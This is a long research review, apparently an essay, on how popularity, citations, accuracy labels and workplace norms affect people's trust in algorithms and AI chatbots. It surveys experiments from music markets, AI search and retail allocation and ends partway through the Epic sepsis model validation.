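Duan and colleagues also found that downloads jumped or dropped abruptly when a program's rank changed, and they read this as a sign of an information cascade. A simpler possible explanation is that a program that rises in the ranking also moves to a more visible place on the page, and some people may download whatever they see first without inferring anything from its rank. Because the researchers observed a real market, they could not separate the effects of rank and visibility, which an experimenter could do by shuffling the list.

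Xia Zhao, Jing Tian and Ling Xue (2020) found that, among apps with the same number of downloads, higher-ranked apps lost more users after adoption, and the difference was larger for complex apps. One possible explanation is that some people chose an app because of its ranking, then found by using it that it didn't suit them. Cumulative download counts don't show these losses because they don't fall when users leave. They may also include downloads that don't reflect real choices, since some developers pay people to download their apps. Bresnahan, Li and Yin (2016) estimate that $100 spent this way improves an app's ranking by 2.2%.

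### Position on the screen

The music experiments are similarly hard to interpret. In the column run, popular songs had high counts and also appeared at the top, and inequality rose much more than in the grid run. Some visitors may have believed that popular songs were better, while others may just have started at the top and stopped before the bottom.

Krumme and colleagues separate two decisions, which songs to listen to and which to keep after listening. In their account, download counts and position influence only the first. They simulated a market in which each song had a fixed chance of being downloaded once someone listened to it, regardless of its popularity. The results were close to the real ones, with a Gini coefficient of 0.52 in the column run against the actual 0.51. So a few hits could dominate because visitors never heard the other songs, even if they misjudged none of the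 songs they did hear.

Their direct evidence is weaker. They show that songs with attractive titles were no more likely than others to win over people who listened to them, but the data they plot come from visitors who saw no download counts, so the data don't show whether a high count makes a song sound better. The simulation supports their account but doesn't rule out that counts have some effect on listeners' judgement.

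The simulation by Krumme and colleagues also limits van de Rijt's optimism. When they extended the simulated column market to 100,000 listens, visitors more often found songs they liked, and downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens. But the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69, and a song's share still differed between worlds by 0.8 percentage points on average. Good songs tended to become the most popular eventually, but luck still had a large effect on the size of their lead.

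*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) tested what happens when people have time to try everything. In computer labs, 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, could listen to ten American hits from 1968 that almost none of them knew. Each had a budget for two songs at €0.99 each. Some saw no cues, while others saw star ratings, download counts or a recommendation. None of these cues significantly changed any song's share of downloads. However, participants who saw download counts listened more, 14.6 times on average compared with 13.0 without them.

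A different layout had more effect. The researchers put the songs in a scrolling list sorted by popularity, with only three visible at once. The top two songs took 45% of downloads, up to 16% more than in the other conditions. Even when all the songs fitted on one screen in random order, the first slot gained up to 5% more downloads than the others. The researchers conclude that popularity cues matter when there is too much to explore, which would explain why 48 songs produced a different result from ten. One qualification is that the cues were truthful.

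The counts and stars were based on the choices of participants who had seen no cues, so these cues marked songs that people already tended to like. The experiment therefore can't show whether false counts would have misled anyone.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, a feed of posts that are currently attracting attention. Each screenshot had ten posts, and the researchers rotated the order so that the same post appeared in different places for different people. They hid the vote and comment counts in half of the conditions. Participants chose up to three posts they wanted to read, then rated some of the posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading.

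A post in the lower half of the screenshot had roughly 40% lower odds of being chosen for reading than the same post at the top, though only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought a post was.

Visible votes had no significant effect on choices or ratings. This is weaker evidence than the result for position because the estimate was imprecise. Showing the numbers could have changed a post's odds of selection by anywhere from a 23% decrease to a 63% increase. All the posts were already popular enough to reach the feed, so the counts did little to distinguish them. The difference between a chatbot with a billion users and one with a few thousand is much larger.

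An item's position in a list may affect trust more when people expect the order to reflect quality. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which search engine users placed undue trust in highly ranked results. People using a search engine may take the top result as the best answer to their question, whereas people scrolling through a feed are looking for something interesting.

### Taste and accuracy

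The effect of exposure probably carries over to AI systems. A chatbot listed first in an app store will attract more users regardless of how accurate they think it is. Its user count will then partly reflect its placement, so a new user who treats the count as evidence of quality will be misled, even if all earlier users honestly judged the chatbots they tried.

The reassuring results on correction apply less well to AI systems because of how these experiments define quality. In the music market, the better song was the one that more people liked when they chose alone, so people's independent preferences couldn't be wrong. A chatbot's answer about a rental contract is right or wrong whatever users think of it. Suppose 60% of people, choosing alone, prefer the less accurate of two chatbots because it writes more confidently. Under van de Rijt's example rule, in which people go halfway between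 their own preference and the crowd's, the market would correct towards that preference, and the less accurate chatbot would end up with 60% of users even if its rival started with 95%.

In one of van de Rijt's seven choices, a visual puzzle with a right answer, the crowd did recover from the false counts. But 69% of participants could find the right answer on their own, and recovery depends on enough people being able to see which option is better.

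In a wine tasting that van de Rijt reanalyses, Robb Willer and colleagues served people three glasses of the same wine, one of them spoiled with vinegar, along with invented ratings from earlier tasters. Between the two unspoiled glasses, about two thirds of people preferred the one with the better ratings. The invented ratings also put the spoiled glass above one of the good ones, but only 17% of people ranked them that way. Most people followed the ratings only when they could taste no difference. Similarly, a user often can't tell which of two fluent AI answers contains an invented legal rule, and so may rely on popularity.

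Outsiders can test accuracy but not taste. A testing organisation can ask two chatbots the same hundred questions about rental law and publish how many each gets right, but no test could have shown visitors to the music site which song they ought to like.

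## Experiments that compare other people's use with evidence of accuracy

One direct way to compare the effects of popularity and accuracy is to tell some people how accurate a program is, tell others how many people have used it, and see which group is more likely to use it.

*Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018) came closest to this test. Participants solved timed mazes for money and could pay to use a helper algorithm that they knew was imperfect. Before deciding, they learned how accurate the helper was, what share of earlier participants had used it, or nothing. Learning about other people's use raised adoption more than learning about accuracy. It also came with less mental strain, as measured by participants' bodily responses.

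Participants may have had a sensible reason to prefer information about other people's use. An accuracy figure leaves buyers to work out whether the helper is worth its price, whereas earlier participants had already made that decision. But if this were the whole explanation, a larger majority should have been more persuasive. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (Judek, 2023), which later summarized the experiment, reports that some participants saw an adoption rate of 54% and others 70%, and that news of earlier use encouraged adoption whatever the rate. At 54%, nearly half of the earlier participants had kept their money, which is weak evidence that the helper was worth its price. Perhaps people took either figure as a sign that paying for help was normal.

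People who bought the helper without any information about it were less engaged in the task and did worse. Those who bought it after learning about others' use were more engaged and did better. This is some evidence against the worry that people stop watching a system once they know others trust it. However, participants chose whether to buy the helper, so the difference may partly reflect who bought it in each group.

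The experiment took place before chatbots reached the public, and Judek points out that it had few participants, each of whom went through two of the four treatments. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, cite it as evidence that seeing others use AI raises adoption more than learning about its accuracy does, but a small study of mazes is limited support for such a broad claim.

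### A forecast that others had used

Judek's own experiment is larger and closer to a real decision about advice. He asked 254 online participants to forecast a share price ten times. They chose whether their bonus for accuracy would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a simple algorithm. Everyone learned that the algorithm had come within 10% of the true price in six cases out of ten. Half also learned that few people before them had chosen it, and the other half that most had.

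Of those who heard that adoption was low, 52% chose the algorithm, compared with 65% of those who heard that it was high. With 127 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The design rules out some other reasons for following a crowd. Participants had to make their own ten forecasts whichever option they chose, so the algorithm saved them no work. They were anonymous and had no colleagues who might blame them for an unusual choice. The main remaining reason is that they took popularity as evidence. Such evidence could be useful because they knew how accurate the algorithm was, but not how accurate they were themselves. The algorithm missed by 8.6% on average, while people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 18.5% and earned 51 cents instead of 83.

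So the crowd steered people towards the better option, although its choices contained very little information. Judek had taken both adoption rates from a single pilot group of 29 people, which he split using a questionnaire about their interest in technology. The algorithm was chosen by 71% of the less interested half (10 of 14 people) and 36% of the more interested half (5 of 14). Both figures were true of the same algorithm, so anyone who could choose whom to count could have presented it as popular or unpopular.

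Judek's results differ from those of the maze experiment, where the size of the majority had no effect. This may be because both of the maze figures were above half, while Judek's fell on either side of it. People may notice whether most others use something but pay little attention to the exact share. If so, growth from a few hundred million users to a billion would add little to the persuasive effect of a chatbot's popularity, but nobody has tested this.

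He also suggests that the cue worked mainly on women and on people with little interest in technology, but the data are too limited to support this. Use rose by 15 points among women and 7 or 8 among men, and by 19 points among the less interested and 11 among the more interested. None of these four increases is statistically significant on its own.

### Approval, links and warnings in AI search

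For *Human Trust in AI Search*, a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 American adults in spring 2024 and showed each of them answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The wording was the same across groups, so any difference in trust came from what surrounded it.

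Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups of roughly 800. One group saw the plain AI answer. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a note that AI had not written it. The other four saw the AI answer with one addition: reference links, coloured marks for uncertain claims, a general explanation of how AI search works, or a line stating that a certain percentage of users had found AI information on the topic helpful. That percentage was chosen at random, from 65 to 95 for positive feedback and from 5 to 35 for negative feedback. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

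| Addition to the answer | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | plain AI answer | +0.09 |
| One bad link in the answer | all links valid | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Uncertainty marks | plain AI answer | −0.16 |
| Only the marks for doubtful claims | marks for both doubtful and supported claims | −0.34 |
| User feedback of either kind | plain AI answer | +0.02 (not significant) |
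| Negative user feedback | positive user feedback | −0.21 |
| Explanation of AI search | plain AI answer | −0.01 (not significant) |

Li and Aral write that positive feedback raises trust and negative feedback lowers it. They directly compared the two kinds with each other, and participants who saw a mixture of both trusted the answers about as much as those who saw neither, so the two effects must have roughly cancelled out. If about half of the answers carried each kind, positive feedback raised trust by around a tenth of a point and negative feedback lowered it by about the same amount. In that case, telling participants that most users were satisfied raised trust about as much as adding a set of reference links.

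All of these effects are small. Similar people's ratings of the same answer typically differed by more than a full point, and even a change in approval rate from about 80% to about 20% moved trust by less than a fifth of that usual spread. The marks for doubtful claims had a larger effect. Based on the same calculation as for feedback, nearly all of the drop in trust from these marks came from answers that showed only those marks. Answers that also marked well-supported claims lost almost no trust. No group saw only the marks for well-supported claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether those marks would have raised trust.

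The warning marks are the closest thing in the experiment to evidence of accuracy. Li and Aral placed them on claims that conflicted with other material online, whereas they invented the feedback percentages. Participants reacted more strongly to the warning marks than to the feedback. Position may explain part of the difference, because the marks were on the doubtful sentences, while the feedback was a single line at the end about the topic in general. The feedback also differs from a user count, because a satisfaction rate can fall to 20%, and the low rates had an effect in this experiment.

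Li and Aral also replaced one reference with a broken link in five of the nine answers, and with a working but irrelevant link in two others. They left out the remaining two because Google's original references were already faulty. One of these, about fighting inflation, cited an article on deflation and recommended some of its remedies. Participants trusted answers with a bad link as much as answers whose links were all valid. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had links, and longest on the first few, but even then Li and Aral found no sign that they had noticed the bad links.

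The result shows that the presence of links raised trust by itself, without readers successfully checking where they led. It does not show that false references work as well as true ones, because only one link per answer was bad, and a reader could miss it by clicking on another or on none.

People also seem to check answers less when they trust them more, though the evidence is slight. Participants spent about one second less on an answer for each additional point of trust they gave it, a relationship that accounts for around a thousandth of the variation in reading time. The uncertainty marks cut the time spent by five seconds, although one might expect them to prompt a closer look. People may have dismissed the answer without investigating.

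### Citations and the people who check them

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how irrelevant citations affect trust. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Some of those shown citations saw web pages that matched the answer, while others saw pages that the researchers took at random from earlier participants' questions.

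People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than matching ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers searched the web for pages that fitted it, so a reader who took even the matching citations for the answer's sources was mistaken.

Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over the citation number to reveal a web address, even if they didn't open the page. Fewer than half of the participants who were shown citations did this even once.

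Answers that participants had checked received lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues did not assign anyone to check, so this result doesn't establish that checking lowers trust, although looking at the addresses should have lowered it if the citations were random. They hypothesized that people check because they already distrust an answer. Another experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), supports this explanation. It studied AI-assisted fact-checking and found that participants who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

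Both processes could be at work, and the data cannot separate them. In the closest comparison from Ding and colleagues, answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55 and answers with no citations averaged 7.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that looking at an irrelevant address cancels the benefit of having a citation, but also the idea that the people who looked were already sceptical. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to pick answers at random and make people check them.

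Ding and colleagues regard citations as a kind of social proof, because a citation suggests that an outside source supports the answer. On that view, references influence people who don't open them in a similar way to popularity cues. But a reference can provide evidence to anyone who opens it, whereas being told that a system has a billion users gives a reader no source to check.

### Choosing among good and bad systems

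Participants in these experiments mostly lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, 330 participants earned ten pence for each right answer. Each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, whether to approve a loan and whether a photograph of skin showed cancer. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time. Bad ones, which the researchers call lemons after the term for a faulty used car, were right 15% of the time.

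The researchers varied the number of lemons in the pool and the labels on the systems. Some participants saw only names. Others saw an accuracy score that always identified two thirds of the lemons. The remaining third scored as high as the good systems, like a chatbot that does well on a published test but poorly in ordinary use. A last group of 30 people, with nine lemons in the pool, also saw a data quality score that identified the one good system with certainty.

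The second column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen system answers correctly, and the third gives the same chance for a randomly chosen system with a high score. Both follow from the design. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. The fourth column combines participants who saw accuracy labels and those who did not.

| Lemons in the pool | Right if chosen blind | Right if chosen by accuracy label | Decisions handed to an AI | Gain from labels per ten decisions |
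|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 more right answers |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 more right answers |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 more (not significant) |

The accuracy labels changed which AI participants used but made no significant difference to how often they used one. With three lemons in the pool, labels cut the odds of picking a lemon by about 90%, and with six by about 60%. In the middle row, a participant should have done the work herself without labels and delegated it with them, because 65% is better than 55%. But participants with labels delegated no more than participants without.

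Only the complete labels increased adoption. Participants who could see which system was right 90% of the time handed over 57.7% of their decisions, compared with about a third for people who faced the same pool with less information. They made the remaining decisions themselves and gave up about five right answers out of 30 as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

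Experience was a poor substitute for labels. Although participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, which is far more feedback than the tenant gets, their guesses about the number of lemons hardly improved over 30 rounds. They overestimated the number when there were few lemons and underestimated it when there were many, so they used AI too little in the good market and too much in the bad one.

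Participants in this experiment could not see what others had chosen, but their choices indicate what a popularity count would have shown. Without labels, people picked lemons about as often as chance would predict, so a count of their first choices would have been uninformative. With accuracy labels, the count would have favored the high-scoring systems, including the lemons among them, and so would have repeated the information in the label. A newcomer who saw both the score and the count might have mistaken them for two separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier model of naive herding, this kind of double counting makes a crowd too confident.

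### When people turn away from algorithms

A large body of research finds that people are quick to stop using a system after it fails, whereas the crowd-following in the maze experiment would suggest that they keep using a popular one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency to leave algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would do as students, and could tie their earnings to their own judgement or to a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

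Abandoning a system because of one error, while ignoring its correct answers, can be far from calibrated trust. Suppose a system is right either 90% or 55% of the time, and it gets nine answers right and one wrong. The error alone lowers the odds that it is the better system by a factor of about 4.5, but the nine correct answers more than make up for it. The ten results should raise those odds about 19-fold.

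Algorithm aversion is therefore a problem of too little trust, and it can persist through the loop that Lee and See describe. It also seems to protect against too much trust, since one visible failure can outweigh a strong reputation. But this only works if people see the failure, as participants in these experiments did and chatbot users often do not.

Several experiments have found the reverse pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, for instance when estimating a quantity from a picture. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate. The two patterns can coexist because people who have not seen an algorithm fail may expect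 a lot of it, and that expectation can make a failure more damaging to their trust.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared the influence of advice from an algorithm and from a crowd. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then received a suggestion attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. As the photographs became harder, participants relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd. They also discounted bad advice more heavily when it was labelled as the algorithm's. On this task, which had a definite answer, the crowd's guesses influenced participants less than the algorithm's advice, which counts against any general rule that people defer to large numbers of people. The experiment did not test whether a crowd's *use* of an algorithm makes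 it seem more trustworthy.

Kornowicz and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Bogard and Shu reversed aversion to an algorithm by presenting it as what people in the workplace normally used. Presenting popularity as a norm works partly because people fear regretting an unusual choice.

Alshakhsi, Babiker and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Impact of Social Proof and Freedom of Choice*, gave 323 Arab participants from the Gulf states and 316 from the United Kingdom four illustrated scenarios. In some scenarios, other people had already used an AI system successfully, and in some, users could choose an alternative such as dealing with a human. Either feature raised trust and lowered perceived risk in both regions. Freedom of choice had the more favourable effect when a scenario had only one of the two features.

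The finding is relevant to the office chatbot, which may have many users because they have no alternative. It is weaker evidence about popularity alone, because the researchers defined social proof as successful earlier use without major problems. This cue combined the number of users with a good safety record, and freedom to refuse still mattered more. Participants judged descriptions of systems they never used, so the result concerns attitudes rather than behavior.

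### Popular and wrong

None of these experiments offered people a choice between a popular system and a more accurate but obscure one, which is the case that matters most for lock-in. Alexander and colleagues gave popularity and accuracy information separately. Judek gave participants both but varied only the popularity. Li and Aral never showed the same person both user feedback and uncertainty marks on one answer, so it is unknown whether the marks would still lower trust in an answer that 90% of users had approved.

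The comparison in the maze experiment also depends on the particular numbers. A helper with a very high accuracy score might have attracted more buyers than one that 54% of people had used, and a mediocre score might have attracted fewer. A better experiment would vary both figures over a wide range and estimate how many points of accuracy people would give up for a given rise in popularity. That number should be close to zero if the earlier users had no way of checking the answers.

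Some evidence suggests that factors other than popularity also influence people more than accuracy does. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) examined whether people wanted a human or an algorithm to make decisions about them, and found that their preferences depended more on relative costs and benefits than on relative accuracy. People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the researchers had assigned first. Popularity may have outweighed accuracy in the maze because accuracy figures are generally unpersuasive, and other simple cues might have outweighed them too. The experiments with AI systems are consistent with this, since accuracy labels changed which system people chose but did not make them use the systems more.

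These experiments were also too short to show how trust changes with experience. Judek's participants chose once, and most of those in Li and Aral's experiment finished within 15 minutes. A popularity cue that moves trust by a tenth of a point at first sight could matter less as people gain experience, or it could determine which system they gain experience with. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions over 18 days with advice from humans or algorithms. When the advice was inaccurate, people tended to use the algorithm's advice less. Their predictions soon came true or failed, so they could learn from the results each day.

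## A retailer's stock algorithm and the pull of colleagues

The strangers who bought the helper in the maze experiment had no special knowledge of it. At work, people follow their colleagues, who may have tested a tool themselves and who will notice if someone refuses to use it. A colleague's test is a good reason to trust a tool, but people also have a reason to use it whether or not they trust it if their colleagues would disapprove of a refusal.

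Tapestry, the New York company behind the fashion brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, employs allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, compared two algorithms that recommended quantities. One was easy to follow because it took a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. The other was a machine learning model, which finds patterns in data instead of applying a written rule. It used 16 weeks of sales plus information such as promotions and holidays, and allocators could not easily trace how it arrived at a number. The allocators got advice from the simple algorithm for half of their decisions and from the machine learning model for the other half.

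The allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't follow, although earlier research had assumed that people trust an algorithm more when they can see how it works. They also did better with that model, even though the two performed about equally well. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown attributes the gap to the allocators' own changes. When they overruled the simple algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. Brown doesn't say how large these effects were.

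To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. When the simple algorithm recommended a surprising number, allocators often made up an explanation of how it had gone wrong and then changed the number. They could do this because they understood the formula, but they overestimated how well they understood the sales behind it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting.

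The allocators checked the algorithm's reasoning against their own intuition, which is not independent evidence. They may have thought this verified the recommendations, but a proper check would have compared past recommendations with what the shops later sold.

### What a colleague's test is worth

The interviews also suggested that allocators were less uncertain about the machine learning model because they knew that some peers with the same experience had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this reassurance combined with the model's opacity, which left allocators with no visible reasoning to dispute.

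The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in acceptance. The experiment varied which model gave the advice but not what allocators heard about their colleagues' part in it. To isolate the effect of colleagues, the company would have had to tell only some allocators about the peer testing.

If the explanation is right, though, the allocators had a good reason to follow their colleagues. Suppose that colleagues who test a tool approve a good one nine times in ten and a poor one two times in ten. If the allocators began by thinking the tool equally likely to be good or poor, their colleagues' approval would raise the probability that it is good to 82%. Approval from a second group that ran its own tests would raise this to 95%. If the second group approved only because the first had, the probability would stay at 82%, whatever the group's size.

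The colleagues' endorsement therefore meets Goldman's condition, because they would have been less likely to give it if the tool had been bad. They also tested the tool on the task it was meant for, and they knew what a sensible delivery looked like. Most people counted among a chatbot's users have not tested it in a comparable way.

But people who help build a tool may become attached to it. If attachment led the testers to approve half of all poor tools instead of a fifth, their approval would raise the chance that the tool was good to only 64%. An allocator who knows that colleagues took part, but not what they tested or found, can't tell which figure applies. The company could settle this by publishing the test results, including cases where the tool did badly.

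### If the tool had been poor

If the machine learning model had been bad, the same reassurance would have cost the company money. Allocators would have accepted more of its bad advice than they accepted from a model they could question, and the stockouts would have come from following recommendations rather than from overruling them. In the example above, poor tools pass the colleagues' test two times in ten, and an allocator who can't see how such a tool works has one fewer way to notice that it is poor.

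Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested the value of overruling an algorithm more directly at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. When they blocked staff from intervening in the algorithm's decisions, profits rose on average, but the effect varied by product. Before the results came in, the researchers had predicted how each product would do if the proposed intervention went ahead. Interventions did more damage where the prediction was worse. They conclude that a firm should block staff where it expects the algorithm to do particularly well, rather than always deferring to it.

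Retailers can find out that a tool is poor sooner than most chatbot users can because they receive sales figures continually. But those figures can hide the error. A shop that sells out of a handbag records the bags it sold but not the customers who left without one. If an algorithm bases its next recommendation on those figures and nobody corrects for the missed sales, it may recommend too few bags again. The low recommendation would seem right to an allocator who looks only at sales.

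### Regret over an unusual choice

Colleagues who haven't tested anything also influence people, because people fear regretting an unusual choice. In 2022, Jonathan Bogard and Suzanne Shu proposed that this fear explains much of what others had called algorithm aversion, since many studies of it were about decisions that people normally make themselves.

In the first experiment, 1,168 Americans read about a patient called Smith, whose blood sample could be analysed by either a doctor or a computer algorithm. Some read that an algorithm nearly always did this analysis, and others that a doctor did. Smith chose either the usual method or the other one, and the result was wrong. Participants then rated how much Smith would regret the choice, from 0 to 6. Choosing the unusual method raised the rating by 1.14 points, about twice as much as choosing the algorithm did (0.58). Participants rated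 Smith's regret 1.72 points higher with the algorithm than with the doctor when doctors normally did the analysis, but 0.55 points lower when algorithms normally did it.

Part of this effect may come from participants treating the norm as evidence. The story described the usual method's results as 99% accurate and gave no figure for the alternative, so participants could reasonably think Smith had turned down a proven method for an unproven one. In a second experiment, participants also said which method they would choose for themselves. Expected regret accounted for only about a sixth of the norm's effect on that choice. Beliefs about accuracy could explain some of the rest.

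The same doubt applies to an experiment with real money. Bogard and Shu showed 911 people ten forecasts of baseball players' careers, along with how the players actually did. The forecasts were identical for everyone, but some people believed they came from a talent scout and others from an algorithm. Participants then read that professional teams mostly relied on scouts, or mostly on algorithms, and chose which of the two would decide their bonus. The odds of switching were more than six times as high among people whose original forecaster was the kind most teams didn't use. No boss or colleague could blame them for their choice. They may have expected to regret an unusual choice, or they may have assumed that the teams knew something.

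Bogard and Shu also found some evidence that people remain willing to use a common algorithm after learning that it has failed. They asked 390 people to read about two travellers who missed their flights, one after taking a cab driver's shortcut and the other after following Google Maps. Afterwards, 72% said they would use Google Maps in a similar situation, compared with 71% in an earlier test where participants had not read about a failure. But the cab driver had failed too, so participants may have lost equal confidence in both.

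### The new analyst

Kornowicz and colleagues studied the question in an office setting. They asked participants living in the United Kingdom to imagine being a newly hired analyst at a consulting firm who has to write a market report and isn't sure how. The analyst can ask a senior colleague or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and walks around to see what others do. Participants then read which option the analyst picked and that the client complained about the report.

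The researchers wrote eight versions of the story, varying whether AI or the senior analyst was the usual source of help, whether colleagues or the boss set the example, and whether the newcomer followed it. Of the 316 people who finished, the researchers excluded 59 who failed questions about the story and 12 who read it implausibly fast, leaving 245. Participants rated their regret on five items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5. The table combines the colleague and boss versions.

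| What the newcomer did | Others usually ask the senior analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the senior analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

Using AI raised regret in both offices. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, the increase was 1.14 points where asking an analyst was the norm and about 0.62 where using AI was. A norm of using AI therefore removed a little under half of the extra regret. People who asked an analyst regretted it about equally in both offices, so going against the norm increased regret only for those who used AI.

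Who set the norm made little difference. Regret was 0.16 points higher when the example came from the boss, but this was not statistically significant. The group averages give a more direct comparison, with going against the norm raising regret by about 0.24 points when colleagues had set it and 0.22 when the boss had. Kornowicz et al. suggest that the boss and colleagues may have seemed too alike in the story, which did not mention the boss's power to reward or punish.

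The relative importance of the two effects differs from what Bogard and Shu found. On a common five-point scale, an unusual choice added about 0.76 points of regret in the blood test experiment, and choosing a machine added about 0.39. In the office, the figures were about 0.25 and 0.89. Kornowicz and colleagues point to the higher stakes of a medical decision and to differences in how the two studies measured regret. Their participants' written answers suggest that blame may also explain the difference. People blamed technology less than they blamed humans, which left more of the blame with whoever had used it. When the newcomer had asked the analyst although everyone else used AI, participants repeatedly commented that the analyst was at fault.

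The office experiment therefore gives only partial support to the idea that people use AI to protect themselves. Even when everyone used AI, the newcomer would have minimised regret by asking the analyst. Participants also rated their feelings about a decision that the story had made for them. The experiment does show that using AI and failing feels less bad when others use it too. This protection probably matters more when the alternative is a less familiar AI tool and nobody is available to share the blame, but neither study tested that choice.

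### Users who don't believe

Even a little protection from blame can lead people to use a system they think is less reliable. Imagine an employee who believes that the office's standard chatbot gets 10% of her tasks wrong and that a lesser-known rival gets 8% wrong. If she expects a failure with the rival to be a third more painful, because she would have to explain why she used it, she treats its 8% error rate as if it were 10.7%. That is higher than the standard chatbot's 10%, so she uses the standard chatbot.

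If enough of her colleagues make the same calculation, more people will use the standard chatbot than believe in it, and each of them will strengthen the norm for the next person. Usage can also understate belief, since an employee who thinks a chatbot is excellent may avoid it in an office where nobody else uses it. The 4.32 in the table may explain why.

The written answers in the office experiment are consistent with this. When Kornowicz and colleagues asked participants to explain the newcomer's decision, they mentioned the quality of the help more often if the newcomer had asked the analyst, and speed, ease and not wanting to bother senior staff more often if the newcomer had used AI. This evidence is indirect, because participants were imagining the reasons for someone else's choice.

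To measure belief separately, an employer could let staff choose a tool in private and pay them for accurate results, so that no one would have to explain an unusual choice. It could also tell everyone how the tools had done in its own tests. An employee who learns privately that the standard tool is unreliable can still excuse using it by saying that everyone does. That excuse is much weaker if she knows her manager has seen the same results. Sharing test results with everyone could therefore change behaviour even among people who already doubted the tool.

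## The Epic sepsis alert: hospital adoption before outside testing

A retailer can check an algorithm's advice against the following week's sales. Hospitals have a harder time checking software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because doctors often can't be sure a patient has it until afterwards. Waiting for certainty is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

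Epic Systems sells electronic health records, the software in which hospital staff enter test results, prescriptions and notes. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which read each patient's record every 15 minutes, produced a score from 0 to 100, and alerted staff when the score passed a level the hospital had set. Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. By June 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

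The published accuracy figures came from Epic, partly from work with hospitals that used the model. Nobody had yet done an independent external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the places where its developers built it.

### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside test of Epic's sepsis alert in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They reviewed 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

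The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63. This means the model ranked about 63% of such pairs correctly, not that it was right 63% of the time, as several news reports said. A much smaller share of its alerts were right.

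The table scales the Michigan results to 1,000 hospital stays, with alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the threshold Michigan had adopted. Antibiotics count as late if they came more than three hours after sepsis began. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still got antibiotics on time, and the table uses that figure to separate on-time from late treatment.

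| Per 1,000 stays | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, antibiotics on time | 17 | 27 |
| Sepsis, antibiotics late | 5 | 18 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 |

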